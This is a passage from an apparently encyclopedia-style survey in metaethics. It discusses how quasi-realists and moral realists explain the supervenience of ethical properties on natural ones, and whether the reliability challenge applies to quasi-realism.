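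This explains why people who make ethical judgements must *generally* respect supervenience, but the principle allows no exceptions. Lying depends on a general practice of telling the truth, because otherwise nobody would believe liars, yet people still lie. Also, if the judgement about 5 May is ethical, someone has departed from the pattern of endorsement while still making ethical judgements. The case for step 5 relied on the claim that nobody can do this. Tiefensee could reply that someone who violates the pattern is still committed to it, just as people who contradict themselves are still bound by logic. But she would then need to explain what gives this commitment its authority, as Gibbard does with plans that people make on different days.

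Tiefensee reports that Kramer has suggested a compromise in which expressivists would give a philosophical account of supervenience as a relation between judgements, and anti-Archimedeans would give an ethical account of it as a relation between properties. Tiefensee doubts whether minimalists can maintain this distinction. They can't distinguish between identical acts being alike and its being true that they are alike. But they can distinguish between explaining why identical acts are alike and explaining why we think so, just as they can distinguish between explaining why summer days are long and explaining why we think they are. Kramer's division of labour therefore seems open to quasi-realists, and it leaves Dreier's question to ethics.

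### An ethical explanation

Atiq makes a proposal of this sort in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*. He suggests that to assert supervenience is to express a desire not to treat situations differently merely because they are distinct. "It makes no difference that Fred is Fred" would then be an ethical claim of the same kind as "It makes no difference which of the patients is richer". Quasi-realists can use this proposal as a reply to Dreier, though Atiq doesn't offer it mainly as one.

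Atiq gives two reasons for the claim. We can't reliably detect the bare identities of things, so people whose desires depended on them would often fail to get what they wanted. More importantly, persons are equals and it is good to treat them impartially, so the mere fact that Fred is Fred is no reason to favour him over Bob. Meyers's objection that our dislike of inconsistency is a contingent attitude doesn't apply here. Atiq holds that Fred and Bob deserve the same treatment because they are equals, not because we happen to want to treat them equally.

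The proposal also has to explain why so many philosophers have thought that supervenience is a conceptual truth. Atiq points out that, if expressivism is true, a person needs only the right impartial motivations, and no observations, to recognise supervenience, so the principle seems *a priori*, as conceptual truths do. We also find it hard to imagine caring about bare identities, so when someone claims to, we may mistake our difficulty for incoherence in what they say. Atiq compares this to our difficulty in making sense of someone who thinks genocide is permissible, though hardly anyone would say that such a person has merely misunderstood a word.

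However, Atiq's first reason doesn't help explain why identical acts *cannot* differ ethically. If people could detect identities as easily as dogs detect scents, they could satisfy a desire to favour Fred as easily as any other desire. But supervenience should hold for those people too.

His appeal to impartiality is more promising, but incomplete. Even if Fred's identity is no reason to think him better than Bob, Fred might still be better for no reason at all. We can exclude this with what Nick Zangwill calls the "because constraint". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, when we judge something to be wrong, we are committed to its being wrong because it has some other property. If ethical differences always have a ground, and bare identity is never a ground, then two people who are alike in every other respect can't differ ethically.

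At least, they can't differ if they live in the same world. Suppose that impartiality mattered in our world but not in another world with the same base facts. It might then be wrong for a doctor here to treat Fred before Bob simply because he is Fred, but permissible for the doctor's counterpart there to do the same. Each world could be uniform within itself, so weak supervenience would hold while strong supervenience failed. To rule this out, Atiq has to say that impartiality matters in every possible world. The same is true of more ambitious ethical explanations. Utilitarianism, for example, implies strong supervenience because acts that are alike in all base respects produce the same amount of happiness, but only if utilitarianism is true in every possible world.

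The ethical explanation presupposes a necessary truth, but this doesn't make it circular. Mathematical explanations also start from necessary truths. For example, every square number has an odd number of divisors because its divisors come in pairs, except for the square root, which pairs with itself. However, the necessary truth about impartiality looks like the sort of thing Dreier wanted to understand, because it connects a base fact, such as that Fred and Bob are both persons, with an ethical one, that they count equally. Quasi-realists who give the ethical explanation therefore still need to say what they mean by calling an ethical truth necessary.

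### Taking our attitudes with us

Franzén answers that when we use "necessarily", we consider other possible worlds but still judge them by our actual sensibility. So when we say that impartiality necessarily matters, we mean, from our present ethical standpoint, that it matters in every possible world. We don't have to discover a force that connects persons with their equality in all of those worlds.

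This still allows for someone whose present attitudes favour one world over another. She might condemn actual embezzlements but not merely possible ones that are exactly like them, simply because the former are actual. Franzén rules her out by assuming that the relevant attitudes are always directed at properties that things in other worlds can share. That assumption is doubtful for the same reason as in the case of Fred. But here quasi-realists can combine his account with Atiq's. Being in this particular world is a non-repeatable property, just like being Fred. So someone who thinks that mere distinctness makes no ethical difference will also think that it doesn't matter ethically which world an act is in. For that reason, she will deny that an embezzlement could have been right in another world with the same base facts.

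This seems to me the most promising reply to Dreier, but its two parts do different jobs.

Atiq's principle gives an ethical reason why identical acts are ethically alike, and Franzén's account of "necessarily" explains why someone who accepts that reason will apply it to every possible world.

In Franzén's framework, strong supervenience comes out true at every pair of a world and a sensibility. Whether this explains supervenience itself without any help from ethics depends on how the pairs are used. In Gibbard's similar framework they represent states of mind, so the result would be that nobody can coherently reject supervenience, and Dreier could ask his question again. In the relativist version that Franzén takes from John MacFarlane, the pairs determine whether a sentence is true as assessed by a particular person. The result would then concern truth, but few quasi-realists would welcome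 a theory on which "Kicking dogs is wrong" is false as assessed by someone who likes kicking them.

### What if nobody had these attitudes?

Two exactly similar acts of cruelty would surely be equally wrong even if nobody had ever had an ethical attitude. If quasi-realists explain supervenience by our attitudes, they may seem committed to denying this.

Hare came close to accepting a consequence of this kind. In a passage that Franzén quotes, he remarks that his taste in rooms might have been different, apparently meaning that different rooms would then have been nice. By the same reasoning, kicking dogs wouldn't be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it. Blackburn replies, as he does about genocide, that this claim is itself an ethical judgement, which our actual disapproval leads us to reject. MacFarlane treats taste in the same way. If a wine lover had never trained her palate on better wines,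 she might have enjoyed a very cheap one, but it doesn't follow that the cheap wine would have been tasty.

Quasi-realists can say the same about supervenience. Suppose someone claims that, if nobody had ethical attitudes, one of two identical kicks to dogs could be wrong and the other not. She implies that onlookers' feelings make the kicks ethically alike. Those of us who think the dogs' pain matters will disagree, since the dogs would suffer equally whether or not anybody cared.

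This gets the counterfactual right, but it may not settle what supervenience depends on. In *Quasi-Dependence*, Berker (2020) argues that the standard quasi-realist account of "It is not the case that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" confuses dependence with counterfactual covariation. A hospital lamp can be lit because of the mains supply even if a generator would have kept it lit had the mains failed. So denying that kicking dogs would be permissible if we approved of it is not the same as denying that it is wrong because we disapprove of it. Berker thinks that expressivists can give a better account of claims about dependence.

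The distinction matters for Dreier's challenge because quasi-realists seem to want two incompatible things. If identical acts are ethically alike *because* of the nature of our attitudes, then at least one ethical truth depends on us, even if it would have held whatever our attitudes had been. If it doesn't depend on us, then Blackburn and Gibbard haven't explained it by describing our attitudes. Quasi-realists can escape by accepting the second alternative and giving an ethical explanation, that identical acts are alike because acts are wrong in virtue of such things as the pain they cause, and never in virtue of which acts they are. But then they must give up Blackburn's claim that the nature of ethical judgement can explain why supervenience is true.

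They would also have two separate explanations, an ethical one of why identical acts are alike and a psychological or functional one of why we judge them alike. It would be odd if these agreed by luck. Someone who accepts the ethical principle will think our practice of judging alike gets things right, but she may still wonder how a practice we need for teaching and coordination came to match an ethical truth that doesn't depend on those needs.

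## How do realists explain supervenience?

Dreier's question arises for realists too. If one of two identical embezzlements is wrong, why can't the other be right? Blackburn's argument concerned what competent speakers can know, and some realists can answer it by pointing to the limits of our concepts. That answer doesn't help with Dreier's question, which is about wrongness itself. Realists who identify wrongness with a natural property have a short answer. Those who think it is a property of its own kind have found the question harder, and a few have rejected supervenience instead.

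### If wrongness is a natural property

Suppose that for an act to be wrong is just for it to fail to maximise happiness. Identical embezzlements can't differ in whether they maximise happiness, so they can't differ in whether they are wrong. We don't need to explain why this failure always goes with wrongness, because they are the same property, just as we don't need to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens.

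Some naturalists identify ethical properties by their role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses candy machines as an analogy. Anything that takes in money and reliably gives out candy is a candy machine, whether it is made of metal or plastic. If two devices are physically identical, either both are candy machines or neither is. If being wrong also means filling a certain role, and only base properties can fill that role, then supervenience follows.

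Mendonça objects that Dreier helps naturalists by assuming, without defence, that natural properties are *closed* under Boolean operations. This means that if G₁ and G₂ are natural properties, so are having both, having at least one, and lacking G₁. Strong supervenience implies only that each wrong act has some base property that necessitates wrongness. An embezzlement has G₁, a cruel joke has G₂, a broken promise has G₃, and so on. The only base property sure to belong to all wrong acts and no others is having G₁ or G₂ or G₃ or any of the rest, and the list may be infinite. To conclude that wrongness is a natural property, one has to add that this disjunction is itself natural, and that properties which necessarily belong to the same things are identical. Neither claim follows from supervenience, and philosophers dispute both. Mendonça concludes that until naturalists defend closure, they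 have no clear advantage over non-naturalists.

This is a good objection to anyone who infers the identity from supervenience, as Frank Jackson does. It seems to me less damaging to the naturalist who identifies wrongness with failing to maximise happiness. That is a single property that we can describe without a list, so she doesn't need to assume that arbitrary disjunctions are natural. She needs independent reasons for the identification, but if she has them, her explanation of supervenience is complete. The objection is more serious for naturalists who think that acts are wrong for many unrelated reasons, since they may be able to describe wrongness in natural terms only by giving a list.

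Identifying moral properties with natural ones makes it harder to explain why an act is wrong *because* of certain natural features, as we think it is. Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, point out that if rightness is maximising happiness, it is hard to see how an act could be right because it maximises happiness, since nothing explains itself. Mendonça (2019), in *Argumentos de superveniência contra o realismo moral robusto*, argues that ordinary reduction by identity leaves naturalists with the same explanatory problem as their opponents, but that Mark Schroeder's "reduction by analysis" can solve it. An analysis explains a property in terms of more basic ones. For example, an animal is a vixen because it is female and a fox, and this is informative even though being a vixen just is being a female fox. So naturalists do best if they can analyse wrongness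 in more basic terms, which Moore's followers think is impossible.

Naturalists who offer no reduction face the same problem as non-naturalists. In *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, Ridge raises it against every theory on which ethical properties are irreducible, including those that classify them as natural.

### Hume's dictum

Non-naturalists hold that being wrong is distinct from fitting a base description D. But if D describes a wrong embezzlement, supervenience commits them to saying that whatever fits D must be wrong. This conflicts with Hume's dictum that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. They can reject the dictum, reject supervenience, or admit that wrongness isn't distinct from base properties.

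The dictum might seem easy to reject, because it is hard to state. Scarlet and red are different properties, since crimson things are red but not scarlet, yet nothing can be scarlet without being red. Defenders of the dictum will answer that scarlet and red aren't distinct in the relevant sense. But if they count properties as distinct only when no necessary connection holds between them, the dictum is trivially true. Its support also comes mostly from intuition. Someone who finds it intuitive that identical embezzlements must be ethically alike may wonder why they should give up that intuition rather than the dictum.

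McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence*, defend a weaker principle that McPherson had proposed in 2012, the "Modest Humean" principle. It holds that a theory's commitment to brute necessary connections between *discontinuous* properties counts significantly against it. Discontinuous properties are radically different in kind, as non-naturalists take ethical and natural properties to be. A connection is brute if it calls for an explanation and has none. A theory with this commitment may still have enough other merits to outweigh it.

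The reason to accept it is that we expect unrelated properties to combine freely. A thing can be red and square, red but not square, square but not red, or neither. But nothing can be scarlet without being red. We can explain this by saying that to be red is to be scarlet, crimson or some other such shade. Similarly, no act can fit D without being wrong. But non-naturalists can't explain this in the same way, because they deny that being wrong consists in fitting D or any other natural description.

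Some realists, like Zangwill, are content to offer no further explanation of supervenience, and Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have suggested that only naturalists have reason to be troubled by the lack of one. David Enoch grants that an explanation would be good to have but doubts that failing to give one matters much. Yet in every other field, metaphysicians treat an unexplained necessary connection as a sign that something deeper is going on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a philosopher who makes an exception for ethics should have a reason.

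### Essences that reach both ways

Perhaps non-naturalists can say that base facts *ground* ethical facts. When one fact grounds another, it makes the other fact obtain without causing it. For example, Roberto is smiling because his face has a certain shape, and any face with that shape is smiling. If base facts fully ground the wrongness of one embezzlement, they also make an identical embezzlement wrong. This explains supervenience, but we still need to explain why these base facts ground wrongness. McPherson calls this problem "bruteness revenge".

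In 2017 Stephanie Leary proposed an answer that draws on work about essence by Kit Fine and others. The essence of a thing is what it is to be that thing. Being unmarried is part of the essence of a bachelor, and we don't need anything further to explain why all bachelors are unmarried. Leary, following Shamik Dasgupta, thinks that facts about essence are *autonomous*, meaning that it is a mistake to ask for a metaphysical explanation of them, just as it is a mistake to ask what causes 2 + 2 to equal 4. If essences explain grounding, the explanation can stop there without leaving anything brute.

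Non-naturalists can't appeal to the essence of badness, since they deny that it includes natural conditions sufficient for being bad. It also doesn't seem to be part of any natural property's essence that whatever has the property is bad. Leary therefore introduces *hybrid* properties, whose essences include both natural conditions sufficient for having them and ethical consequences of having them. Pain might be one. Suppose it is part of the essence of pain that anyone whose C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) are firing is in pain, and that painful experiences are bad. Then the firing of C-fibres grounds pain, and pain grounds badness, but badness remains a property of its own kind. Leary suggests that being courageous, being a promise and being a reason may also be hybrids.

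The proposal is ingenious, but it depends on many specific claims about essence being true. Toppinen (2017), in *Essentially grounded non-naturalism and normative supervenience*, points out that the essence of a hybrid must specify *all* the natural conditions sufficient for it. If octopuses feel pain through some other mechanism, and the essence of pain leaves this out, it won't explain why two identical octopuses must both be in pain. The hybrids must also jointly cover every possible way of being bad. If something could be bad without having a hybrid property, it might differ in badness from something identical to it in base respects.

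Toppinen doubts that there are any hybrids. Retributivists think that it isn't bad, all things considered, when someone who has done terrible things suffers. They know what pain feels like and may know all the neuroscience, so if they are wrong, their mistake seems to be about ethics, not about what pain is. Retributive injustice has the opposite problem. Being wrong is plausibly part of what it is for a punishment to be retributively unjust, but the link to natural facts fails. Someone who thinks that nobody has the sort of free will that could make punishment just or unjust will deny that punishing an innocent man is retributively unjust. Even if she is wrong, she could know perfectly well what retributive injustice is.

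One might reply that people can also understand the word "water" without knowing that water is essentially H₂O. Toppinen answers that we use "water" for the stuff that fills lakes and falls as rain, whatever it turns out to be, whereas nothing about retributive injustice suggests that it has a hidden natural essence. This is persuasive about his examples, though he allows that not everyone will share his intuitions about pain. His more general diagnosis is more convincing. Having a daughter makes someone a parent because being a parent is just having a child. Essences explain necessary connections between properties this closely related, but non-naturalists deny that badness is so closely related to anything natural.

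McPherson and Plunkett reach a similar conclusion by asking what we have reason to believe. Suppose someone explains George's hatred of broccoli by saying that it is part of George's essence to hate broccoli. If an infallible oracle confirmed this, we could stop asking for an explanation. Without the oracle, we have little reason to believe it just because it would explain his hatred. So they extend the Modest Humean principle to *any* unexplained fact that stops discontinuous properties from combining freely, including autonomous facts. Hybrid properties violate this principle, but the essence of water doesn't, because water and its molecules are the same sort of thing.

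They grant that Leary has given a "possibility proof", a coherent set of claims that would explain supervenience if they were true, and report that Leary accepts this description of the paper's main argument. To be convincing, a non-naturalist still has to show that the claims are true. It is also unclear whether someone who accepts them would still be a non-naturalist, since a theory with Leary's hybrids is a kind of naturalism on a classification that McPherson and Plunkett take from Gideon Rosen.

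### Principles that explain

When asked why a particular lie was wrong, people often say both that it was a lie and that lying is wrong. Fogal and Risberg think that a full explanation of any particular ethical fact has this form, with three parts: a natural fact (the act was a lie), a general principle (lying is wrong) and the fact to be explained (the act was wrong).

Whether an act is wrong depends only on its natural features and on which ethical principles are true. If the fundamental principles are necessary, they are the same in every possible world. So two embezzlements with the same natural features can't differ in wrongness, even if they occur in different worlds, and this is why the ethical supervenes on the natural. Naturalists and non-naturalists can both use this explanation.

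It matters that the principles help explain why particular acts are wrong. Berker has argued that they merely summarise particular cases. On this view, each act of embezzlement is wrong wholly because it has certain natural features, and "Embezzlement is wrong" records the pattern. Fogal and Risberg object that nothing about one case then guarantees anything about another, so it would be "a kind of modal miracle" if the pattern held in all possible worlds.

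They describe two ways in which a principle could do more than summarise. The *nomic view* models principles on laws. A generalisation such as "All acts that maximise happiness are required" seems to hold because of its instances, so it can't explain them. Fogal and Risberg therefore borrow an operator from Martin Glazier and write the utilitarian principle as

x maximises happiness <<ₓ x is morally required

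This means roughly that an act's maximising happiness makes it morally required. The claim is general and could be true even if no act maximised happiness. Similarly, being crimson makes a thing red, even in a world where nothing is crimson.

*Moral platonism* instead distinguishes two properties that we call "wrong". One belongs to kinds of act, such as lying, and the other to particular acts, such as the lie Matti told yesterday. Fogal and Risberg find some evidence for this in the way we talk. We can say that lying is wrong yet widespread, and only a kind can be widespread. For a particular act to be wrong is just for it to belong to a wrong kind. Matti's lie was therefore wrong because it was a lie and lying is a wrong kind of act. The two properties are linked by definition, so the wrongness of lying as a kind is the only substantive ethical fact in the explanation.

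Platonism also helps with a worry about explaining supervenience by principles. Realists usually think that ethical claims are true because of which things have which ethical properties, so it seems backwards for them to use the truth of a principle to explain which things have those properties. Platonists can say that the principle "Lying is wrong" is itself true because of a property that lying has.

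On either view, non-naturalists have no explanation of why the fundamental principles are necessary. Fogal and Risberg accept this as "the bullet non-naturalists bite", but insist that the remaining worry is no longer about supervenience. They add that the principles may be "transcendental" in Fine's sense, meaning that their truth doesn't depend on how things turn out in any world. "Either it is raining or it isn't" is true in every world, but in some because it is raining and in others because it isn't. The fact that seven is prime doesn't depend on circumstances in this way, and perhaps the wrongness of lying doesn't either.

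The comparison clarifies what sort of necessity non-naturalists have in mind, but it doesn't explain why ethical principles have it. Being prime is plausibly part of what seven is, but being wrong isn't obviously part of what lying is, and if it were, we would be relying on Leary's essences again. McPherson and Plunkett's extended principle therefore counts against brute ethical principles too. Still, the non-naturalist has made progress, because she may now have only a handful of unexplained principles, or just one if she is a utilitarian, instead of a separate unexplained connection for every base description of a wrong act.

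### A weaker necessity

T. M. Scanlon also explains particular facts about reasons by combining contingent non-normative facts with "pure" normative principles, which he suggests are metaphysically necessary. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2020) asks what status these principles have. Elsewhere Rosen defends a different answer for non-naturalists, based on Fine's notion of *normative necessity*.

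This kind of necessity resembles that of natural laws. The laws of nature rule out travelling faster than light, but many philosophers think that those laws could have been different. Similarly, the basic ethical principles may rule out a right act that fits D, even though they fail in the remote worlds that Rosen allows for. Since it is then not metaphysically necessary that what fits D is wrong, non-naturalists no longer violate Hume's dictum.

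Rosen also suggests two reasons why this is hard to believe. Our judgements about worlds with other ethical principles may be unreliable because those worlds are so far from our own, and we may confuse what is normatively impossible with what is impossible without qualification. The second is plausible, since people rarely distinguish these kinds of impossibility outside philosophy.

But then it is a brute fact which basic principles our world has. Dreier objects that this makes a loving parent merely lucky that the love isn't evil. Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, raises a different objection. Realists of this kind think that persons are especially valuable. If Rosen is right, it is contingent both that persons are valuable and that there are any persons. So our world happens to contain persons and also happens to be one where persons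 matter, and Vogelmann thinks that realists can't leave so striking a match unexplained. The match is less striking if almost anything could have been valuable, because most worlds would then contain something of value, and we should be less surprised that ours does.

### Giving up supervenience

Hattiangadi argues more directly that non-naturalists should deny that ethical properties supervene with metaphysical necessity. Let N be a complete description of the positive non-moral facts about our world, and let T say that nothing exists beyond what N requires. Let M be any moral truth, for instance that suffering is intrinsically bad. Supervenience then implies

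□(NT ⊃ M)

In words, it is necessary that if N and T are true, so is M. Hattiangadi claims that we can conceive of N and T being true and M false. Even if utilitarianism is true and the driver of a runaway trolley may kill one person to save five, we can conceive of a situation exactly like the driver's in natural respects in which killing the one is forbidden. If what we can conceive is generally possible, supervenience is false.

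The usual reply compares our uncertainty about ethics with uncertainty about how many protons plutonium has. This works well for naturalists, who can say that wrongness, like plutonium, has a natural essence that we may not know. But Hattiangadi's argument assumes non-naturalism, and non-naturalists deny that wrongness has such an essence. They would do better to compare ethics with arithmetic. Someone who has never tried to factorise 8,633 can imagine that it is prime or that it isn't, though it is 89 × 97 and couldn't have been prime. If ethical principles are also necessary truths that we discover by reflection, our ability to imagine them false may show only that we haven't reflected enough. Hattiangadi can reply that no amount of reflection on what wrongness and killing are would reveal a contradiction in the rival principle. Moore would have agreed, so non-naturalists who follow him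 need another reason to believe that the rival principle couldn't have been true.

If supervenience is false, non-naturalists don't have to explain it, but they have to accept that even the complete natural description of the embezzlement doesn't guarantee that it was wrong. If an identical act in another world was right, nothing in the manager's conduct, motives or circumstances accounts for the difference. Sidgwick thought we could not admit this sort of arbitrariness in ethics. McPherson and Plunkett find the case for supervenience compelling, but suspect that non-naturalists have no tolerable alternative to denying it. I think an unexplained ethical principle is easier to tolerate than denying supervenience. A non-naturalist who says that cruelty is necessarily wrong can still explain why two identical acts of cruelty are both wrong, even if she can't say why the principle is necessary.

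## Does the reliability challenge apply to quasi-realists?

Most people believe that cruelty is wrong, that people should normally keep their promises and that parents should look after their children. Quasi-realists share these beliefs and add that they are true, and would be true whatever anyone thought. Yet people could have had very different ethical beliefs, and some have. Whole societies approved of slavery and of killing over insults. If ethical truth doesn't depend on what we believe, why are so many of our ethical beliefs true? Philosophers call the demand for an explanation the reliability challenge. They first addressed it to realists, and they disagree about whether quasi-realists have to meet it too.

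### From mathematics to ethics

The challenge comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Platonists think numbers are abstract objects, which have no location and cause nothing. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about such things. According to Berry, who calls this the access problem, Benacerraf relied on a causal constraint on knowledge, roughly that we can know about something only if we are causally connected with it. Platonists can reject the constraint and cite our knowledge of numbers as a counterexample. Hartry Field's 1989 version is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge. Field asked Platonists to explain why mathematicians' beliefs are so often true.

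Field later illustrated the worry with two people, John and Judy. Suppose someone believes that they have nothing to do with each other, then learns that observers have seen them near each other countless times over the past year. Any one of these meetings could be chance, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. The person would naturally conclude that John and Judy are connected, perhaps as a couple. Likewise, if Platonists have to treat the match between mathematicians' beliefs and the facts about numbers as chance, we have a reason to doubt Platonism.

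The challenge is difficult to state precisely without making it too easy to meet. A Platonist might describe how mathematicians came to accept their axioms, add that the axioms could not have been false, and claim to have explained why mathematicians accept truths. Berry discusses Øystein Linnebo's worry that Field's official formulation is trivial, and recommends staying close to Field's informal idea that we should avoid theories that commit us to coincidences. The same advice applies in ethics, where most philosophers also think the basic truths are necessary.

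David Enoch, Joshua Schechter and James Dreier have all raised Field's question about ethics. Dreier (2012), in *Quasi-Realism and the Problem of Unexplained Coincidence*, compares our ethical beliefs with our beliefs about temperature. We are mostly right about how hot things are because we can feel heat, and presumably we feel it fairly accurately because people who couldn't left fewer descendants. This explains why so many of our beliefs about temperature are true, which a separate explanation of each belief would not do. Dreier thinks that nothing similar explains why we are right about ethics. As Golub points out, the explanation Dreier wants needn't be evolutionary, but it must be as unified and illuminating as this one.

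Subjectivists can easily explain why our ethical judgements are reliable. If an act is wrong because we disapprove of it, it is no surprise that we disapprove of wrong acts. Naturalists who think ethical facts cause some of our ethical beliefs can appeal to that causal link. Non-naturalists seem to be in the worst position, because on their view ethical facts neither cause our beliefs nor depend on them. Quasi-realists also say ethical facts don't depend on our beliefs, and they don't think we detect these facts as we detect heat, so they appear to have the same problem as non-naturalists.

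### Explaining and debunking

The reliability challenge is different from a debunking argument, though the two are easy to confuse. A debunking argument starts from a claim about why people hold certain beliefs and concludes that something is wrong with holding them. If Carla learns that she suspects her neighbour of stealing her bicycle only because she dreamt it, she should drop the suspicion. Sinclair and Chamberlain describe two ways of using such arguments in ethics. Sceptics like Richard Joyce conclude that our ethical beliefs are unjustified. Others argue that our ethical beliefs *would* be unjustified if a certain theory were true, and so reject the theory. Sharon Street argued against realism in this second way in 2006.

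The reliability challenge is a question rather than an argument, and those who raise it grant that our ethical beliefs are mostly true. They are more like someone who knows that Carla's hunches about thieves are usually right and wonders how she does it. Carla's friends, by contrast, doubt that her neighbour is a thief.

Because the question grants so much, anyone answering it may rely on ethical claims, just as we may rely on empirical claims when explaining why our eyes are reliable. That explanation mentions rods and cones, which we know about only through observation, and nobody could explain the reliability of *all* empirical beliefs without assuming some empirical truths. It is less clear what one may assume in reply to a debunker. If she says that evolution has led us away from the ethical truth, she must be relying on some view about what that truth is, so her opponents can presumably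 rely on theirs. But if she says only that the origins of our beliefs deprive us of evidence for them, her opponents may not be entitled to use those beliefs in their defence.

Some debunking arguments against quasi-realists have nothing to do with the reliability of ethical beliefs. Christos Kyriacou argues that expressivists replace the hard question of what goodness is with the easier question of what people are doing when they call something good, and that people who replace hard questions with easy ones are prone to bias. If Kyriacou is right, we should distrust belief in expressivism. Sinclair and Chamberlain reply that expressivists do answer the hard question. Expressivists first say that nobody can analyse "good" in other terms and that the property realists have in mind does not exist, and then turn to what people are doing. Realists may not like this answer, but it does address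 the hard question.

A philosopher who can't meet the reliability challenge may still become vulnerable to a debunking argument. Schechter doesn't think it very worrying merely to lack an explanation of why some way of thinking is reliable, since we lack explanations of many things. It is worse to have a strong reason to suspect that no satisfying explanation exists. Golub leaves open whether our ethical beliefs would then lose their justification or fail to be knowledge, or whether the theory in question would just be less attractive than its rivals. In *Why Answer the Epistemic Challenge?*, Pickering complains that metaethicists agree that a satisfying theory must explain our reliability, but have not adequately explained why we should want such an explanation. This is a fair complaint about the more ambitious claims. But we can support the modest claim, that a theory is worse for committing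 us to a large coincidence, using only the kind of reasoning we use about John and Judy.

### Which beliefs?

Sinclair and Chamberlain distinguish two reliability challenges in ethics. A *content-focused* challenge is to explain why the ethical beliefs we actually hold are mostly true. A *mechanism-focused* challenge is to explain why beliefs formed in a certain way, such as by well-informed and impartial reflection, are mostly true, including beliefs that nobody has formed but somebody could. Similarly, we might ask why the attributions in a museum's catalogue are mostly right, or why curators who compare brushwork generally reach the right attribution, including for paintings that nobody has examined yet.

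They call beliefs that result from such reflection "carefully formed". The mechanism-focused challenge is then to explain why a conditional of the following kind holds, which Blackburn discussed in 1984:

- Generally, if we were to believe *p* as a result of well-informed, impartial reflection, then *p* would be true.

Sinclair and Chamberlain think this is the more interesting challenge, partly because it assumes less. Many people believe that most human beings, for most of history, have been badly wrong about slaves, women, foreigners and animals. They might hesitate to say that our actual ethical beliefs are mostly true, but they could still think that careful reflection usually leads to the truth. The conditional also rules out an unhelpful answer. Someone could go through her beliefs one by one, saying that she believes murder is wrong and this is true because murder ends lives, that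 she believes random violence is wrong and this is true because it causes suffering, and so on. Even if she were right each time, she wouldn't have explained why her way of thinking about ethics tends to produce true beliefs.

Quasi-realists can't reject the reliability challenge as meaningless on their view. It requires only the assumptions that there are ethical facts, that we have beliefs about them, and that carefully formed ones are generally true. Sinclair and Chamberlain observe that people assume all this in ordinary ethical life, and quasi-realists set out to vindicate what people ordinarily assume. The challenge therefore applies even though quasi-realists imitate ordinary practice and not the realist's theory of it. They could escape it by denying that careful reflection is generally reliable, but they would then give up one of the assumptions they set out to vindicate.

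### Street's charge

In 2011 Street argued that quasi-realists face the same coincidence as realists. She starts from a plausible view of where ethical beliefs come from. People who believed that incest was wrong tended to avoid it, which helped them leave healthy descendants, so the tendency to form this belief could spread whether or not incest was wrong. Evolution can't explain everything a person believes, but the rest of the explanation, which concerns her upbringing, culture and experiences, doesn't seem to require ethical facts either. If what is valuable doesn't depend on our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for causes unrelated to value to have led us to value the right things.

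A quasi-realist might reply that this objection applies only to people who believe in ethical facts of a special metaphysical kind. When Blackburn says that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it, he is expressing an attitude to cruelty. Street grants this, and argues that quasi-realists can interpret the objection in the same way. If "Value is independent of our attitudes" is an ethical claim, then "In that case, we would be right about value only by coincidence" can be an ethical objection to it. Quasi-realists who find the objection convincing have a reason to stop saying that value is independent of our attitudes, even in their own sense of the words. They could remain expressivists, though Street wonders what expressivism would then achieve, since we would still be arguing about whether value depends on us.

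This argument is clever because quasi-realists have always insisted that mind-independence is a matter for ethical debate. But their interpretation of mind-independence makes the coincidence harder to see. On their account, to say that the wrongness of beating a donkey doesn't depend on our opinions is to reject the policy of consulting our opinions when we could consider the donkey. Someone who considers the donkey doesn't seem to be relying on luck. Street would answer that the luck comes earlier, in which values we ended up with. She describes imaginary people with perfectly coherent values that differ wildly from ours, such as a Caligula who values torturing others and a person who values counting blades of grass. If we had turned out like them, we would have considered other things and been just as confident.

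### Defending our judgements from within ethics

Gibbard, replying to Street in the same year, conceded that one sort of realism, which he called "vast" realism, is hopeless. On this view, ethical facts must meet all the standards we apply to facts about our surroundings, so we can know them only if science can explain how we keep track of them. Gibbard recommended that quasi-realists instead imitate "tempered" realism, which holds that some ethical facts are independent of us but that we can know the basic ones without such an explanation. Blackburn, in an unpublished reply, also defends our judgements by ethical argument. For example, we are certain that nobody has a reason to torture children for fun, so Caligula, who disagrees, is wrong, and we are better judges than he is.

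Gibbard's earlier book suggests a principled reason for lowering the standard, which can otherwise look like a way of making sure that ethics meets it. If ethical judgements are plans, then nobody can make them coherently without trusting her own ability to plan, because a person who distrusted all her planning could not settle on anything. Even if Gibbard is right about planning, this wouldn't explain why our ethical judgements are reliable, just as a climber's need to trust her rope doesn't explain why it holds.

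Street compares our situation to a lottery in which each coherent system of values is a ticket and only one ticket wins. It might seem absurd for someone to be sure she has won just because she holds her own ticket, but we know that lottery tickets have equal chances because we know how the draw works. Nobody has described a draw that gives Caligula's values the same chance of being correct as ours, and someone who thinks that torture is obviously bad has no reason to give them the same chance. The comparison therefore assumes that we should set aside all our beliefs about value before working out the odds, which Blackburn can reasonably refuse to do.

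Gibbard and Blackburn therefore have a fairly good reply to Street if she is asking them to *justify* their confidence. They do less well with the reliability challenge, which is to explain how we came to be right, granted that we are right and Caligula is wrong. Sinclair and Chamberlain suspect that the two replies amount to going through our beliefs one at a time.

### Can new words create a coincidence?

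Dreier has a more radical defence of quasi-realism, on which there is no coincidence to explain. In Golub's reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the desire-like attitudes that ethical claims express don't face a reliability challenge, then giving people words to express those attitudes can't create one.
2. Those attitudes don't face a reliability challenge.
3. So quasi-realists don't face one either.

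To support step 1, Dreier asks us to imagine an ethical language developing in stages from a purely descriptive one. Suppose some villagers hate to see anyone beat a donkey, but have no words for this attitude and can only report that a man is beating a donkey. First they acquire a cry that they use at such sights. Then they replace the cry with a predicate, "wrong", and learn to use it in negations and conditionals. Next, when they agree about what is wrong, they start to say "That's true" and to call what they agree on a fact. Finally they say that beating donkeys would be wrong even if nobody minded it. Dreier challenges his opponents to find the stage at which the coincidence first appears.

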